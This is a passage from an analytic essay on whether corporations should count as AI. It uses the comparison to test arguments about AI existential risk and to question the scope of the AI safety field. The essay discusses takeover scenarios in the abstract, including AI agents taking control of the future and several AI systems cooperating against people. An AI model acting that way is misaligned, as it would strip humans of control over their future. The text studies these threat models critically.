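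Researchers can also find mistakes in arguments about AI by checking whether the same arguments apply to corporations. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, which Katja Grace and Nathan Young compiled in 2024, lists reasons to think AI could cause human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe, with objections to each. One argument is that people will build AI agents with goals of their own, won't know how to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and will make the agents so competent that they end up controlling the future. One objection is that this seems to apply to corporations too, so anyone who accepts the argument has to explain why corporations aren't an existential risk.

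Grace had set out the objection more fully in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, by rewriting the case for AI risk with "corporation" in place of "AI". In this version, companies are goal-directed because that is profitable. Nobody knows how to give a company exactly the goals people want, and one that aims only to maximise revenue might be useful for years before it had enough influence to do blatant harm. Companies are also far more capable than individuals, so the argument implies that they will gradually take control of the future. Yet most people expect companies to cause ordinary problems, not to end the world.

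Grace mentions three possible replies. The people who make up a company can restrain it to some extent. Companies may also not be intelligent enough to take over, or not coherent enough, because their members want different things. Yudkowsky's Arbital article suggests a fourth reply, that a company trying to take over the world would face other companies, governments and a public that think as fast as it does and are at least as clever.

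The fourth reply seems to best explain why no company has taken over, since it doesn't require companies to be stupid or kind. The first explains why a company would be unlikely to kill everyone even if it could. But as Grace says, anyone who relies on these replies should add them to the original argument as conditions. The conclusion would then be only that AI is dangerous if it has no human members to restrain it, acts coherently, and is far more capable than both companies and anything else that might oppose it.

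That is a better argument, because people can investigate each condition. An organisation made up entirely of AI agents already meets the first. If several AI systems of similar ability had different goals, they might restrain one another as companies do, and the last condition would not hold. They might also cooperate against people, which companies have less reason to do because they consist of people.

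The AI Impacts list also uses companies as a reason for reassurance. To the argument that people will lose control by handing decisions to more competent AI systems, AI Impacts replies that people aren't helpless against companies, even though companies are more competent than any individual. Customers keep track of which companies are trustworthy, and companies compete for their business. The same might happen with AI systems.

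Kulveit and colleagues use companies to alarm readers, for instance by describing how the tobacco industry influenced laws and culture. Both sides accept that companies behave better when they need customers, but they disagree about whether AI systems will need customers. Studying companies alone can't settle that disagreement.

Finding a gap in an argument this way doesn't require the wide definition either. The argument about competent agents applies to anything that has goals and enough ability to achieve them, so a company that fits that description is a test case whether or not it is called AI.

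### Yudkowsky's three charges

Yudkowsky ends the Arbital article with three complaints about comparing companies to a superintelligence. All three depend on the differences he lists between the two, such as the superintelligence's speed and ability to copy itself.

He uses the term *noncentral fallacy* for the mistake of treating an untypical member of a category as though it were typical. For example, calling Martin Luther King a criminal is literally true, because he broke laws, but people associate the word with robbery and violence. A listener may therefore feel some of the usual disapproval although none of the usual reasons apply. Similarly, someone who hears that companies are superintelligences may conclude that we already know how superintelligences behave.

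The charge is fair against anyone who argues from the name, as Stross's phrase "slow AIs" encourages people to do, but not against Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, who say which features contracts and rewards share and where the likeness ends. Yudkowsky allows for this, since he objects only to the extent that the differences matter to the question being asked. For example, a company's slowness matters a great deal to whether governments could stop a hostile AI, but hardly matters to whether a bonus will distort what an agent does.

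He next criticizes the argument that superintelligence is no more dangerous than corporations, which he describes as "precedented therefore harmless". A simple calculation shows how the wide definition could encourage this argument. If something hasn't happened in *n* previous cases, *Laplace's rule of succession* estimates the chance that it will happen in the next one as 1/(*n* + 2). Critch and Krueger mention the rule when discussing natural disasters. Humanity has survived the last 100 centuries, so the chance that nature will wipe us out in the next one is at most about 1/102, or 1%.

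Suppose that ten million companies have existed and none has destroyed humanity. If companies count as AIs, the same rule gives a chance of about one in ten million that the next AI will do so. The arithmetic is correct, but the rule assumes that the next case resembles the earlier ones. The fact that a bakery has not destroyed humanity is no evidence about whether a system that thinks a thousand times faster than people and can copy itself would do so.

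Yudkowsky is therefore right about this argument, but his objection doesn't apply to Grace's. She asks for the missing premise that would explain why AI differs from companies, rather than inferring that AI is harmless because companies are. She still concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern. The record of companies is also an odd source of comfort, given how many people the tobacco industry has killed.

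The last charge is that people change the subject. Yudkowsky says that anyone who answers worries about superintelligence by calling corporations "the real danger" is derailing the discussion, unless they have first argued that superintelligence is harmless or sufficiently unlikely.

This is reasonable when the discussion is about what a superintelligence would do, but his condition is too strict when people are deciding where to spend money or effort. Someone could think superintelligence is both dangerous and likely, and still argue that a given sum would do more good if spent on restraining companies. They would have to compare the two uses of the money, which many people who call corporations the real danger don't do. Companies are also part of the subject because they build most advanced AI and decide how quickly to release it.

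All three charges are stronger against the wide definition than against the comparison. Saying that companies *are* AI, rather than that they resemble it in certain ways, makes it easier to skip the question of which ways.

### Company law as AI safety

A wide definition would also change what counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that a research project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. They reject the common practice of limiting the field to catastrophes that future systems might cause, because this excludes work on present harms such as biased decisions and loss of privacy. They also reject treating AI safety as a branch of engineering, which would exclude much philosophy and policy research.

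They chose their account by asking what a concept of AI safety should do. They wanted it to explain why the field's central projects belong together and to help people reduce harm. They point out that a field's boundaries affect what researchers read, whom they work with and which experts governments consult.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini don't discuss whether companies are AI, but if companies are, their account would make research on preventing harm from companies part of AI safety research. That would include most of company law and antitrust (the law against monopolies and price-fixing), along with accounting standards and factory inspection. If enhanced people also counted as AI, AI safety research would include research on the side effects of drugs that students take to concentrate.

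A supporter of the wide definition might welcome counting antitrust work as AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want researchers to judge projects by how much harm they prevent, and breaking up a monopoly might prevent more than another study of chatbots. But the enlarged field would do badly by Harding and Kirk-Giannini's own standards. A study of price-fixing and a study of a neural network's internal workings seem to have little in common beyond the aim of preventing harm from something people made, and people who do one would have little idea how to judge the other. The term "AI safety expert" would also be less useful to governments seeking advice, because it could refer to a specialist in mergers.

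Companies could also exaggerate their safety efforts more easily. Harding and Kirk-Giannini worry about *safety-washing*, in which developers talk about safety while resisting effective regulation. Under the wide definition, an AI developer could truthfully count the salaries of its accountants and competition lawyers as spending on AI safety.

The field can study the relevant parts of company law without a wide definition of AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini already count research on how AI helps private companies concentrate power as AI safety research, because that is a harm from AI systems in the ordinary sense. An antitrust lawyer who asks whether one firm should control most of the world's AI models is therefore doing AI safety research under the narrow definition, while one who studies a supermarket merger is not.
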